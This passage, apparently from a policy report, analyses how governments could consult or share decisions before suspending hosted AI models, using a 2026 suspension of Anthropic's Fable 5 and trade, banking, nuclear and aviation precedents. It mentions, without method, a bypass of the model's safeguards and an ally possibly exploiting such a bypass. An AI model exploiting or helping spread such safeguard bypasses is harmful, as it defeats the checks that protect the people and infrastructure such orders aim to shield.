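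Customers would do better to ask for promises that the provider can keep while obeying an order. The provider could promise to tell customers within an hour of receiving an order, unless the law forbids it, and to share what it knows about how long the disruption is likely to last. It could also keep an older model available as a backup, let customers test their work on it in advance, and refund them for the missing service. Anthropic could have kept most of these promises on 12 June, since it published a statement that evening and its older models were still running.

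## Consulting other governments before deciding

A customer who held every one of those promises would still have no influence on the order itself. People outside the deciding country can influence it only if they reach officials while those officials can still change their minds. In the hours before a suspension, it will mostly be other governments that can do this, because they have duty officers, testing institutes and staff cleared to read classified information.

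### What counts as consultation

English courts still judge whether a consultation was genuine by a test from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, a 1985 case in which parents challenged the London council's plans to close and merge schools. A public body must consult while its proposal is at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take account of what they say.

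The Gunning test carries over to AI models fairly easily, though no foreign government could sue Washington under it. American officials would be consulting Britain about a suspension if they asked before the decision was final, showed British experts the evidence, and answered the experts' points. The answer may be short and unwelcome. If British testers said that a bypass was trivial, Commerce could reply that classified reports suggested otherwise, and sign the order. But if officials didn't have to reply, they could leave the message unread without anyone outside knowing.

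Most contact between allies falls short of this. A government can truthfully say that it keeps an open line of communication with its allies without consulting any of them, because the phrase doesn't specify who calls whom, when, or with what evidence. Britain's contact with Washington in June seems to have begun only after the decision had been made, when Britain reportedly requested an exemption from the order.

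A government can test a model and still not be consulted about it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had evidence from its own tests of Fable 5, but as far as anyone knows, no American official asked for it.

### The shrimp and the turtles

The closest legal precedent is a trade dispute over shrimp fishing. A 1989 US law banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that kill sea turtles, unless the State Department had certified the country that caught the shrimp. In practice, governments got certified by requiring their trawlers, like American ones, to carry turtle excluder devices, which are hatches that let turtles escape from the net. The rule at first covered only the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, where governments had three years to adapt. Then an American court ordered the administration to apply it worldwide, and the other governments had about four months. India, Malaysia,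 Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, accepted the purpose of the ban but not the way the United States had applied it. WTO members may restrict trade to conserve natural resources if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in the same position. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with governments in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the four complainants. The Appellate Body also faulted the US certification procedure, which gave foreign governments no formal chance to be heard or to answer arguments against them, no written reasons and no right of appeal. Governments that were refused certification found out from the absence of their names on the published list.

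The United States kept the ban but changed the procedure. In 1999 it began to accept foreign programmes that protected turtles about as well as its own, and to send governments provisional findings they could respond to. It also opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to reach an agreement before it could impose a ban. In 2001 the Appellate Body rejected that argument. It ruled that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate were enough, because a duty to reach agreement would give every country in the negotiations a veto.

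So the rulings support a duty to consult but stop well short of requiring a shared decision. Some of their details also closely match what happened in June 2026, when Lutnick let approved American organisations resume using Mythos 5. A Dutch utility had no known procedure for applying and had been given no reasons it could dispute.

The precedent concerns goods, though, so as law it applies only weakly to hosted models. The WTO's agreement on services, GATS, contains a very similar ban on arbitrary discrimination, but the Appellate Body was less demanding when it applied GATS to online gambling in 2005. A lower panel had faulted the United States for not consulting Antigua before restricting foreign betting sites. The Appellate Body overturned that finding, reasoning that consultation has an uncertain outcome and so cannot count as an alternative to the restriction. Like the WTO's rules on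 goods, GATS mainly protects suppliers, such as Antigua's betting sites, and does little for customers whose supplier has stopped serving them.

Security is the larger obstacle. Both the goods and the services agreements let a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in an emergency in international relations, and neither subjects that action to the condition that decided Shrimp–Turtle. In 2019, a WTO panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that judges may still check whether such an emergency exists, but the United States has always maintained that each country judges this for itself. A government that lost could also leave the case unresolved by appealing, because the appeals tribunal has had no quorum since December 2019.

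ENISA therefore could not have used Shrimp–Turtle to regain access to Mythos. The rulings are more useful as a description of a procedure that governments can tolerate. The United States has accepted it for a quarter of a century without ending the turtles' protection or giving any foreign government a veto.

### The channels that exist

In principle, the G7 has the right members for a quick consultation: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, with the European Union taking part. Its leaders had an early opportunity when they met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both Anthropic models were offline. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's, joined a working session on the last day. The leaders agreed to share data and "impartial evaluations" of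 AI models and to work towards common methods for assessing them. They asked the G7's cyber expert group, which brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, to improve information sharing where appropriate. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that they also discussed an access scheme for trusted partners. None of these steps required anyone to consult other governments before issuing another order.

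The digital ministers discussed the subject again online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese newspaper account, is based on Japan's provisional translation of the French chair's statement. The chair called for a coordinated approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents from frontier models. Ministers also discussed what developers could do to reduce risks at each stage, including before release. As reported, the statement covers developers' conduct and information sharing but does not mention what a government should do before it withdraws a model.

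Its most promising passage is about a dedicated high-level group, which ministers considered as one of several options for joining up the G7's work, including when something serious and fast-moving happens with a frontier model. They did not set it up. Such a group would be useful because officials with only an evening to act would not want to spend it working out which existing channel to contact. 春夏冬 counts four G7 channels that a model crisis could concern: the digital working group, the cybersecurity agencies' group, the financial cyber experts, and another cyber group under the foreign ministries. A suspension that disrupted a bank's defences would concern all four.

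Canada wants a more permanent arrangement. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had spoken to G7 counterparts about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested a body similar to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair and which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries and a few others. The Financial Stability Board can recommend standards and publish reviews of how well members follow them, but it cannot order members to comply.

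A technology board built the same way would leave each home government free to decide, while showing other members the evidence early. That meets two parts of the consultation test. Whether it would also make the home government answer depends on rules that Canada has not published. An evaluation before release would also reveal little about a flaw found three days afterwards, as happened with Fable 5, unless the board could reconvene quickly. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) shows that the prime minister was still making the case in November. There was still no board on 3 December, when Solomon told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*.

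A wider group of governments signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with companies that include Anthropic and OpenAI. The list has grown since the day of signing, when Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and left the text open to others. The signatories promise early warning systems and timely information about serious incidents. They make no commitment to a standing arrangement between governments beyond exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers agree to build in ways of shutting their models down, but no government promises to consult anyone before telling a developer to use them.

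*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China did not sign either. For decisions to suspend a model, the American absence matters more than any weakness in the wording, because the US government can switch off the models that most of the signatories use.

The specialists already have their own network. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the European Commission, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, set it up in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods for testing models. They have no authority over one another's governments, but they are the most likely to know whether a reported bypass is serious. The G7 chair and the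 Paris signatories both want to use the network.

Consulting other governments can only help if they have access to the models. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the two companies shared new models with partners. Officials may have a good reason for going first, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software can also find them in the software that runs American power stations. But if Britain's AISI sees a model only after Washington has finished with it, British experts will have little to contribute to any decision made before then.

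The EU has also sought a direct channel with the United States. At the start of July, according to Axios, an EU delegation was there to settle the scope of a technology dialogue and how often and at what level the two sides would meet. They expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. A regular dialogue could give each side the names and phone numbers of the people to call, which is most of what an emergency consultation needs, but meetings scheduled months ahead would not help on the day of a sudden order. Because each side's safety decisions affect the other, a duty to consult would also have to bind the European Commission. It would need to warn the US government before asking an American company to withdraw a model from Europe.

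The United Nations has the widest membership but is the slowest option. In 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states and to companies, researchers and campaigners, with a first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026 and another for New York in 2027. Governments could use the Dialogue to agree that affected countries should be consulted, but it meets for only a day or two a year, too rarely for them to consult each other there on individual decisions.

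| Channel | Who takes part | What it can do | How far it has got | Does it cover suspensions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 high-level group | G7 members and the EU | Link the G7's separate working groups | An option in the October 2026 statement | Not expressly; a suspension could count as a fast-moving development |
| Canada's technology stability board | Under discussion with the G7 | Evaluate models before release | Proposed; no board by 3 December 2026 | Not in what ministers have described |
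| Paris declaration | Nine governments, without the US or China | Share information and warnings | Signed in November 2026 | No; it covers risks and incidents |
| EU–US technology dialogue | The EU and the US | Discuss models, chips and cybersecurity | Officials were settling its scope in July 2026 | Could do, if the two sides agreed |
| Network of AI institutes | Government testing bodies, including the American and British ones | Compare tests and results | Working since 2024 | No; it could supply evidence |
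| UN dialogue | All UN member states and other interested groups | Hold an annual discussion | Created in 2025 | No |

The Trump administration would prefer that none of these become an institution. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that, before a G20 meeting in September, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create new bodies for governing AI. Lutnick, who had signed the June order, was one of the meeting's hosts. Stan expected the position to shape three months of negotiation before the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December. The position does not strictly rule out consultation, which depends more on governments having contacts and using them regularly than on a formal body. But other governments would have to rely on each administration to keep consulting them.

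### What American law gives a foreign party

American agencies usually have to publish a draft of a new rule and consider comments, which a hospital in Portugal can submit as freely as one in Ohio. Congress exempted export controls from that procedure, so no one abroad had a right to see Lutnick's letter before it went out.

Once American officials have identified an emerging technology, the Export Control Reform Act requires the State Department to propose adding it to the lists of sensitive goods that dozens of countries agree on in international export control groups. If the groups have not added it within three years, the American agencies may consider whether the United States should keep controlling it alone. Congress evidently thought that controls work better when allies apply them too. But the talks with other governments come after the American decision and can take years, whereas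 Fable 5 was offline for eighteen days.

A law on frontier models could fill the gap with one clause requiring officials to ask listed foreign testing bodies for their views before a suspension, or within a few days of an urgent one, and to record the bodies' answers. The clause would be more useful if it also covered informal requests like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. Otherwise, officials could avoid the duty by asking a company to hold a model back instead of issuing an order.

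### What other governments could add

Consultation might catch mistakes. One of the main facts in dispute in June was whether other public models could do what Fable 5 had done. This was unusually easy to check, because a laboratory only had to give them all the same task. AISI was well placed to do so because it already knew Fable 5, had no investment in Anthropic, and did not have to defend an American order.

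A second opinion helps most when it is independent of the first. As an invented example, suppose American testers judge correctly whether a flaw is serious in 80% of cases, and British testers are equally accurate but make unrelated mistakes. The two would agree in 68% of cases, and when they agreed they would be right about 94% of the time. In the other 32%, their disagreement would show officials that the question was unsettled. In reality their mistakes would overlap, because the two groups share methods and may both rely on what the developer tells them. If they always made the same mistakes, the second opinion would delay the decision without improving it.

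The result also doesn't settle what to do. Officials may reasonably suspend a model on a one-in-three chance that it is dangerous, if the danger is grave enough. A disagreement gives them a reason to choose a measure they can easily reverse, or to put a short time limit on it.

Foreign governments also know things about their own countries that Washington doesn't. ENISA could have said in a two-line message that it was using Mythos to look for flaws, and what work it would have to stop if it lost access. Britain could have named any hospital that relied on Fable 5 for urgent work, or said that it knew of none. Officials could have inferred from the second answer that a week's suspension would probably do only modest harm.

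The benefit to trust is harder to measure. Bitter argues that the suspension strengthened the other G7 members' sense that depending on American AI was a liability, and several of them are now spending heavily to reduce that dependence. Some of that spending would have happened anyway, and a telephone call on 12 June would not have stopped France from wanting its own frontier model. The call might have let allied ministers tell their parliaments the next morning that they had seen the evidence, which would have been better than saying they were looking into the consequences. But if officials asked for advice and visibly ignored it, they might lose more trust than if they had never asked.

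### Speed

The simplest objection to consulting other governments first is that there isn't time. An attacker needs only minutes with a dangerous model, and ministries take longer than that to answer a letter.

In June, officials had most of a day between Amazon's warning and Lutnick's letter, and they used part of it to argue with Anthropic. They could have called AISI during those hours without leaving Fable 5 running any longer than they did.

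Other cases will leave less time, and time zones will make consultation harder. When the letter arrived in the late afternoon in Washington, it was 10:21 pm in London, 11:21 pm in Brussels and 6:21 on Saturday morning in Tokyo. A six-hour deadline is fair only to a government that has someone awake who knows the subject and is allowed to speak for it. This is a reason to name contacts in advance and rehearse with them, as cybersecurity agencies already do for large attacks. A government that hasn't replied by the deadline should be treated as having no comment, so that it can't delay an order by not responding.

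If even six hours is too long, officials can issue the order and consult afterwards. Under European product law, an authority that skips a company's hearing in an emergency must hold one as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The same rule could have given allied governments a hearing within a week of the June order, and Fable 5 stayed offline for eleven days beyond that week.

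Hearing from other governments after a suspension begins is weaker than consulting them beforehand, because by then a minister has publicly defended the order and officials have a reputation to protect. Under the Gunning test, such a hearing counts as consultation only on whether to continue the suspension. It works better if the order expires on a fixed date, because someone must then make a new decision, which the allies' evidence can inform. The Atlantic Council's proposed 30-day limit would set such a date, though the model's users might prefer a limit of ten days.

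### Secrecy and leaks

Secrecy is a stronger objection to consultation than speed, because faster communication does not solve it. Officials might need to hide how the bypass works, where intelligence came from, or that they are about to act, since advance notice could prompt a rush of misuse.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of governments consulted. Suppose each government that hears of a planned order has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with five governments and about 64% with fifty. The 2% is a guess, but for any plausible figure, consulting a handful of governments is much safer than consulting every member of the United Nations.

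Experience with software flaws suggests that a fairly large group can keep a secret for a while. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected most of the world's computers. The companies worked on repairs with their partners for seven months, and the news broke only six days before the agreed date. But those companies all wanted secrecy because disclosure would have hurt each of them, whereas a government that expects to lose a model its banks depend on has a motive to warn the banks. People who hold a secret may also decide for themselves whom to tell. Intel told some Chinese customers about the flaws before it told the US government.

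Officials can give each body only the information it needs. A cleared expert at Britain's AISI may need the full method to test it, but a finance ministry needs to know only that a particular model may become unavailable and for roughly how long. The expert can then say whether the flaw is real, and the ministry can say what a shutdown would disrupt, without either learning the source of the intelligence.

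Some evidence will still be too sensitive to share with other governments. Without it, a partner can't test the claim that a model is dangerous, and its advice on the danger will be of little use. It can still describe the likely effects in its own country, so secrecy is a poor reason not to consult it at all. A harder problem is that an ally may have conflicting interests. Intelligence agencies collect software flaws, and a friendly agency that learned how to get past a model's safeguards might want to keep using the method for a few more weeks. The US government has grounds to worry about this even with Britain, and Britain would have the same grounds to worry about the US if it were making the decision.

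### Commercial lobbying

Governments also represent their companies' interests. Germany might oppose a suspension because a German software firm has built its products on the model. France and Canada have model developers, Mistral and Cohere, that could win customers while an American rival is offline. An official who asked these governments for advice could get an argument for their companies' interests presented as a risk assessment.

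Excluding foreign governments does not keep business interests out of the decision, though. The June order began with a warning from Amazon, which had invested billions in Anthropic and also sells computing services to Anthropic's competitors. Nobody has shown that Amazon acted for commercial reasons, and giving the warning may have been the responsible thing to do. But officials listened to Amazon directly, and they could treat a foreign ministry's evidence with the same interest and suspicion.

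It helps to ask other governments for facts that someone can check later, such as how many hospitals use the model for emergency work and what they would do without it. Asking whether they support a suspension invites lobbying. Officials could also publish the submissions once the danger had passed, which would embarrass a ministry that had exaggerated the harm it would suffer. Testing institutes are safer to consult than trade ministries because their staff will want other specialists to believe them next time.

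### Partners outside the G7

Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked for partners to be included in the process and told Axios that controls would then be "synchronized". This argument is about practicality as much as fairness. If the United States cuts off a customer who can still reach the same model through a partner's data centre, the restriction fails. A partner that helped draw up a control will understand its purpose and have more reason to enforce it.

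The argument is strongest for governments with a part in enforcement, such as those with large data centres. It gives no claim to be consulted to a country that has only users or an ageing power grid. Sharaf speaks of "trusted partners and strategic partners", and such countries will seldom be on that list, even though they may have the most to lose when a home government lets a dangerous model run.

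The existing channels mostly leave out governments outside the G7. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the G7 ministers' meeting in October, but only for the item on protecting young people online, according to 春夏冬. The talks on AI security were for the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Kenya does belong to the network of AI institutes, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris declaration. Dozens of other governments have joined a friends group that supports the G7's principles for AI developers, but joining does not mean they will be consulted before a decision.

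China's absence causes a different problem. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which no one can withdraw after release, and Beijing is their home government. Bitter treats China's exclusion as an unanswered challenge to the G7's claim to speak for the world. It also means that a G7 group cannot ask Beijing to delay a release while others repair their software. Washington is very unlikely to show Chinese officials how to get past an American model's safeguards. But the two governments could still warn each other, without giving details, that a coming model makes a certain kind of attack easier, and each would have a selfish reason to listen.

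Small countries could make themselves easier to consult with little effort. Each year, a government might file a page with the network of institutes listing the public services that depend on foreign models, the old systems that a new model might endanger, and a phone number that someone answers at night. American officials with only a few hours could read fifty such pages without revealing that an order was coming. The pages would be partly out of date, and officials could not ask follow-up questions about the particular flaw. Still, if a country will never be among the first five that officials call, a page on file is the most likely way for the person deciding to learn about its circumstances.

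## Sharing the decision between countries

When a government sends evidence to Washington, whether within a six-hour deadline or on a page filed months earlier, American officials still decide whether to use it. If the decision were shared, several governments would make it together, by agreement or by vote. No governments yet share decisions about AI models in this way. Researchers and policy advisers have proposed arrangements that range from accepting one another's tests to creating a treaty body with its own inspectors.

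### Six ways to share a decision

Suppose American officials want to suspend a hosted model, while most partner governments that have studied it think it is safe. The table shows how six designs would handle the disagreement. The home government gives up the least authority in the top row and the most in the bottom row.

| Design | How it works | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing, separate decisions | Governments test the model together, then each decides for itself | Washington suspends it |
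| Mutual recognition | Each government accepts the others' safety assessments in place of its own | Washington suspends it, unless it has promised to accept a partner's finding that the model is safe |
| Lead regulator with a college | The home government must seek agreement with a fixed group of regulators by a deadline, and decides alone if they fail | Washington suspends it after the deadline |
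| Majority vote | Each member has one vote | It stays on |
| Veto | Every member must agree before anyone suspends a model | It stays on, and would even if only one partner objected |
| International authority | A treaty body decides, and governments carry out its decisions | The body decides, and Washington must comply |

When a bank operates in several EU countries, its supervisors already work together in a college, chaired by the lead supervisor, who oversees the whole group. They have four months to agree on how much capital the group must hold. If they fail, the lead supervisor decides for the group after considering the others' assessments, though any of them can first take the dispute to the European Banking Authority.

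A college for AI models would have to finish its work in days, or hours in an emergency. American officials would give up little by joining one, since they would still make the final decision, but they would have to justify suspending a model to specialists who had seen the same test results.

### A US review agency that allies could rely on

In July 2026, Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, proposed that Congress create an independent agency to review the security of frontier models. Before release, each model would go through a 30-day review in which outside testers would check the results and the agency would write up its findings. If someone reported an acute threat from a model, the agency could open a 72-hour emergency review and then order a temporary restriction. The order would lapse if the agency did not justify it in writing within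 30 days, and courts could review it.

Three days looks very short for an emergency review, since developers test their own products for months. Rasser replies that the agency would only have to check one reported flaw against results it already held from the earlier review. If an emergency review had begun when Lutnick sent his letter in June, it would have ended on Monday afternoon. Unless Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 voluntarily, the model would presumably have stayed available all weekend, which officials who feared an imminent attack would have found hard to accept.

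The agency could also choose from a range of remedies. For a narrow jailbreak, it might require only a repair and monitoring. A model that gave moderate help to criminals could stay available to fewer customers, with closer logging of its use. The agency would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. Having these options would help users abroad even if no foreign government had a vote, because a dispute like the one in June might end in a repair instead of a worldwide shutdown.

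Rasser proposes bringing in other countries later. Allies would first recognize each other's security evaluations, then agree on common test standards, and perhaps one day align their export controls. The first participants would be the members of the international network of AI testing institutes, plus India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Allies would gain an inside view of American models they already depend on, and their companies would not have to repeat the same tests in every country.

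The first two steps seem to be in the wrong order. Some common standards probably have to come first, because a French regulator will want to know that an American test measures roughly what a French one would before accepting its result. Recognition would also usually mean allies accepting American findings, since Rasser says that most allied institutes lack the access, computing power and staff with security clearances to review frontier models. Britain is an exception. Rasser says its institute spends roughly ten times as much as the American centre that would form the agency's technical core, which has about 30 staff.

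Mutual recognition also doesn't give allies a say over a suspension. If Britain accepts an American finding that a model is safe, and the American agency later reverses it, Britain loses the model like everyone else. To gain any influence, British officials would need the United States to promise in return that it would accept, or at least answer, a British finding that the danger was small. Rasser does not say whether the United States would make that promise.

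### Common standards backed by control of chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes institutions modelled on those that control nuclear energy. National regulators would still decide whether a company may train or release a model. An International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write the safety standards that those regulators apply and check that countries follow them. It would also help countries share in the technology's benefits.

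Under a second proposed agreement, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would enforce the agency's standards by selling the most advanced chips only to countries that meet them. Companies train frontier models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and making those chips depends on a few firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A government that let its companies train dangerous models would therefore lose access to new chips, though no one would overrule its decision on any particular model.

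Regulators would judge a model on evidence such as the developer's risk assessment, independent tests and reports from data centres. In time, the agency might send inspectors. Belfield expects this to grow gradually out of the existing testing institutes. The IAEA took about thirteen years after its founding to agree standard rules for inspections, so a government worried about next year's models would need something else in the meantime.

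Belfield also sets out possible voting rules for a joint project in which the United States and its allies would build frontier models. The project could require consensus, give each country one vote, or give more votes to countries that pay more, as the International Monetary Fund does. Belfield expects none of these, because the members might deadlock or the United States might be outvoted. Belfield thinks it more likely that Washington would decide and either notify or consult its partners. They would still have some leverage, since they could withdraw their money, staff and equipment.

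That forecast is probably right for most designs on the list, but the chip agreement shows that a country can have influence without a vote. The Netherlands has no frontier developer to rival the largest American ones, but it is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need. Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold, so an arrangement based on such leverage would leave it with about as much influence as it has now.

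### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

The most ambitious of these proposals is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that building it with current methods could lead to human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt. Their draft treaty would stop companies from training more capable general models, perhaps for decades, but people could keep using existing ones.

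The treaty would ban companies from using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model, with exemptions for uses such as medical technology. That limit is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. To use between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, a company would have to show its code and data to American and Chinese inspectors on site, and both inspectors would have to approve in writing before training began. Smaller projects would not need permission.

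An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, but either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Scher and colleagues would also require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's order. A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. But the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so as drafted, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to monitor the other. If those agencies found evidence of a project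 to build superintelligence, the treaty would let any member respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force, and the council would review the action afterwards.

For users elsewhere, the agreement would replace one distant decision-maker with two. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. They could also join debates if the council invited them. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council would be quicker and would better reflect the real distribution of power. If the danger is as grave as they believe, people in Kenya may gain far more from the limits than from a vote on them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty today.

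### Why the voting rule matters

Suppose seven regulators, about as many as would sit in the high-level group the G7 has considered, each test a model and vote either to stop it or to let it run. Suppose also that each regulator wrongly judges a safe model dangerous 5% of the time and correctly recognises a dangerous one 90% of the time (both figures are invented), and that their mistakes are unrelated.

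If any one of the seven regulators can stop a model, a safe model gets through only when all seven judge it correctly. The chance of that is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so they stop about 30% of safe models. If all seven must agree to stop a model, they stop a dangerous one only when every regulator recognises it, which has a chance of 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

Requiring a majority of four makes both kinds of error much rarer, because at least four regulators have to make the same mistake about the same model. The regulators would stop about one safe model in 5,000 and miss about one dangerous model in 370.

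| Who can stop a model | Safe models stopped, unrelated mistakes | Dangerous models stopped, unrelated mistakes | Safe models stopped, partly shared mistakes | Dangerous models stopped, partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator, deciding alone | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of seven | 30% | Almost 100% | 18% | 95% |
| All seven together | Almost 0% | 48% | 2.5% | 69% |
| Any four of seven | 0.02% | 99.7% | 2.5% | 95% |

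Real regulators' mistakes would overlap, as those of American and British testers would. The last two columns show the results if, half the time, all seven regulators rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, right or wrong. A majority vote is still the best rule overall, but it stops about 130 times as many safe models as before. If the seven always reached the same verdict, the voting rule would make no difference.

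Under mutual recognition, a regulator that accepts an American test result saves money but inherits any mistake in it. Countries that plan to vote together should therefore probably keep some tests of their own, even if developers complain about the duplication.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem that the 30% figure illustrates. In its model, each member of a group can take a step alone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the step's value with some error. The step is taken if even the most optimistic member alone thinks it worthwhile, so the group acts too often, although nobody is selfish or biased. If the step does harm equal to the typical error in one member's estimate, a group of only four takes it about half the time.

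The same thing happens in reverse when any member can block a step, because the most pessimistic member then decides for everyone, just as the most worried of the seven regulators does. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example, though they accept that many of these vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement.

Once one country allows an open-weight model to be published, the files spread everywhere, so a single wrong approval affects every country. Suppose developers in seven countries build open-weight models with the same dangerous ability at about the same time, and each home government decides alone whether to allow publication. If each regulator independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving, the chance that at least one does is about 52%. The least careful government can therefore decide the outcome for every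 country, even if all seven are fairly careful.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Members can share their evidence before deciding. They can also give their own opinion less weight, since one member's decision to act changes the outcome only if everyone else has decided not to. Or they can accept a majority vote, which follows the middle opinion and so limits the influence of extreme ones. None of these requires a treaty, and a government could start giving its own opinion less weight immediately by asking why no other country had reached the same conclusion.

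It is less clear who should vote. If only countries able to release a frontier model take part, every voter will have chosen to build one and may be too favourable to releases. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility of including everyone affected, and question whether a country that intends to ignore the result should have a vote. Excluding such a country would be fair in most organisations, but a vote on models hosted in the United States would achieve nothing if the United States were excluded.

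### A veto over release and a veto over suspension

A veto protects different people depending on what it blocks. If any member can block a release, the veto protects people who might suffer an attack, such as those in the poor country with an old power system, but some safe and useful models never reach users. A veto over suspensions protects people who depend on a model, such as patients at the hospital in Porto. It puts people exposed to attack at greater risk, because under the figures above a dangerous model would stay on more than half the time.

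A foreign veto over a release also restricts the home government much less than a foreign veto over a suspension. American officials who lose a vote on a release can ask the developer to repair the model and try again. It is hard to imagine any government accepting a foreign veto over a suspension. American officials would have to leave a model running on servers in their own country while they believed criminals were using it against their citizens.

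A country could ask for the narrower right to keep the model on for its own users only. But a criminal with a Portuguese account could attack a power company in Ohio, so the United States would still bear part of the risk that Portugal had accepted.

Giving every member both vetoes would be worse than giving them either one alone. A cautious government would have more reason to block a release because it would know that any other member could keep the model running afterward.

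Scher and colleagues' draft includes a form of each. Either inspector can keep a large training run from starting. If the director-general tightens a limit in an emergency, either council member can end the change after 30 days by refusing to extend it. The second power seems unwise in a treaty meant to prevent extinction, but neither Washington nor Beijing would likely join without some protection against an overcautious director-general.

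The strongest case for sharing power over a release concerns open-weight models, because nobody can suspend them after release. Members might reasonably let a minority block publication. If three of seven regulators could block a model and their mistakes were unrelated, they would wrongly block about 0.4% of safe models and miss only 0.02% of dangerous ones. A hosted model needs less caution at release, as long as someone can turn it off quickly.

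### Aircraft, CoCom and Wassenaar

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when countries decide separately. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded its fleet the day after the second crash, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still vouching for the aircraft. Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March and Canada early on the 13th.

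The FAA issued its own grounding order later on 13 March. Its acting head had said a day earlier that there was no basis for one, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). He attributed the change to new evidence from the wreckage that made the two crashes look more alike. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, described the United States as the last hold-out, though Japan and Russia did not formally act until the next day.

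The other regulators knew less than the FAA about how the aircraft worked, and several admitted that they were acting as a precaution, but they were right to act. The travel site The Points Guy cites Boeing's influence as the largest American exporter, which may have made an early order harder in Washington than in London. A home government can be too gentle or too harsh with its own company, and in either case foreign regulators may see the danger more clearly.

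This case fits poorly with the unilateralist's curse, because China acted first and alone and turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters have often done good, but warn that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The groundings were also far from independent. FlightGlobal notes that observers could at first attribute China's decision to politics, and reports that other countries' orders came slowly at first and then rapidly. Dozens of countries grounding an aircraft within three days is weaker evidence that it was unsafe than dozens of separate investigations would have been.

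Other countries played a larger part in the aircraft's return. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the new pilot training. Nine foreign authorities, including China's, joined a technical review of how the FAA had approved the flight-control system. Before lifting its grounding order on 18 November 2020, the FAA dealt with the recommendations about the aircraft. Each country still decided for itself. Europe waited until January 2021 to clear the aircraft, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

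Separate decisions work fairly well for aircraft, because a country that closes its airspace protects the people under it, but they work less well for AI. If France blocked an American model, French users would lose it, but a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a French hospital. French regulators also couldn't keep a hosted model running after the US government had switched it off.

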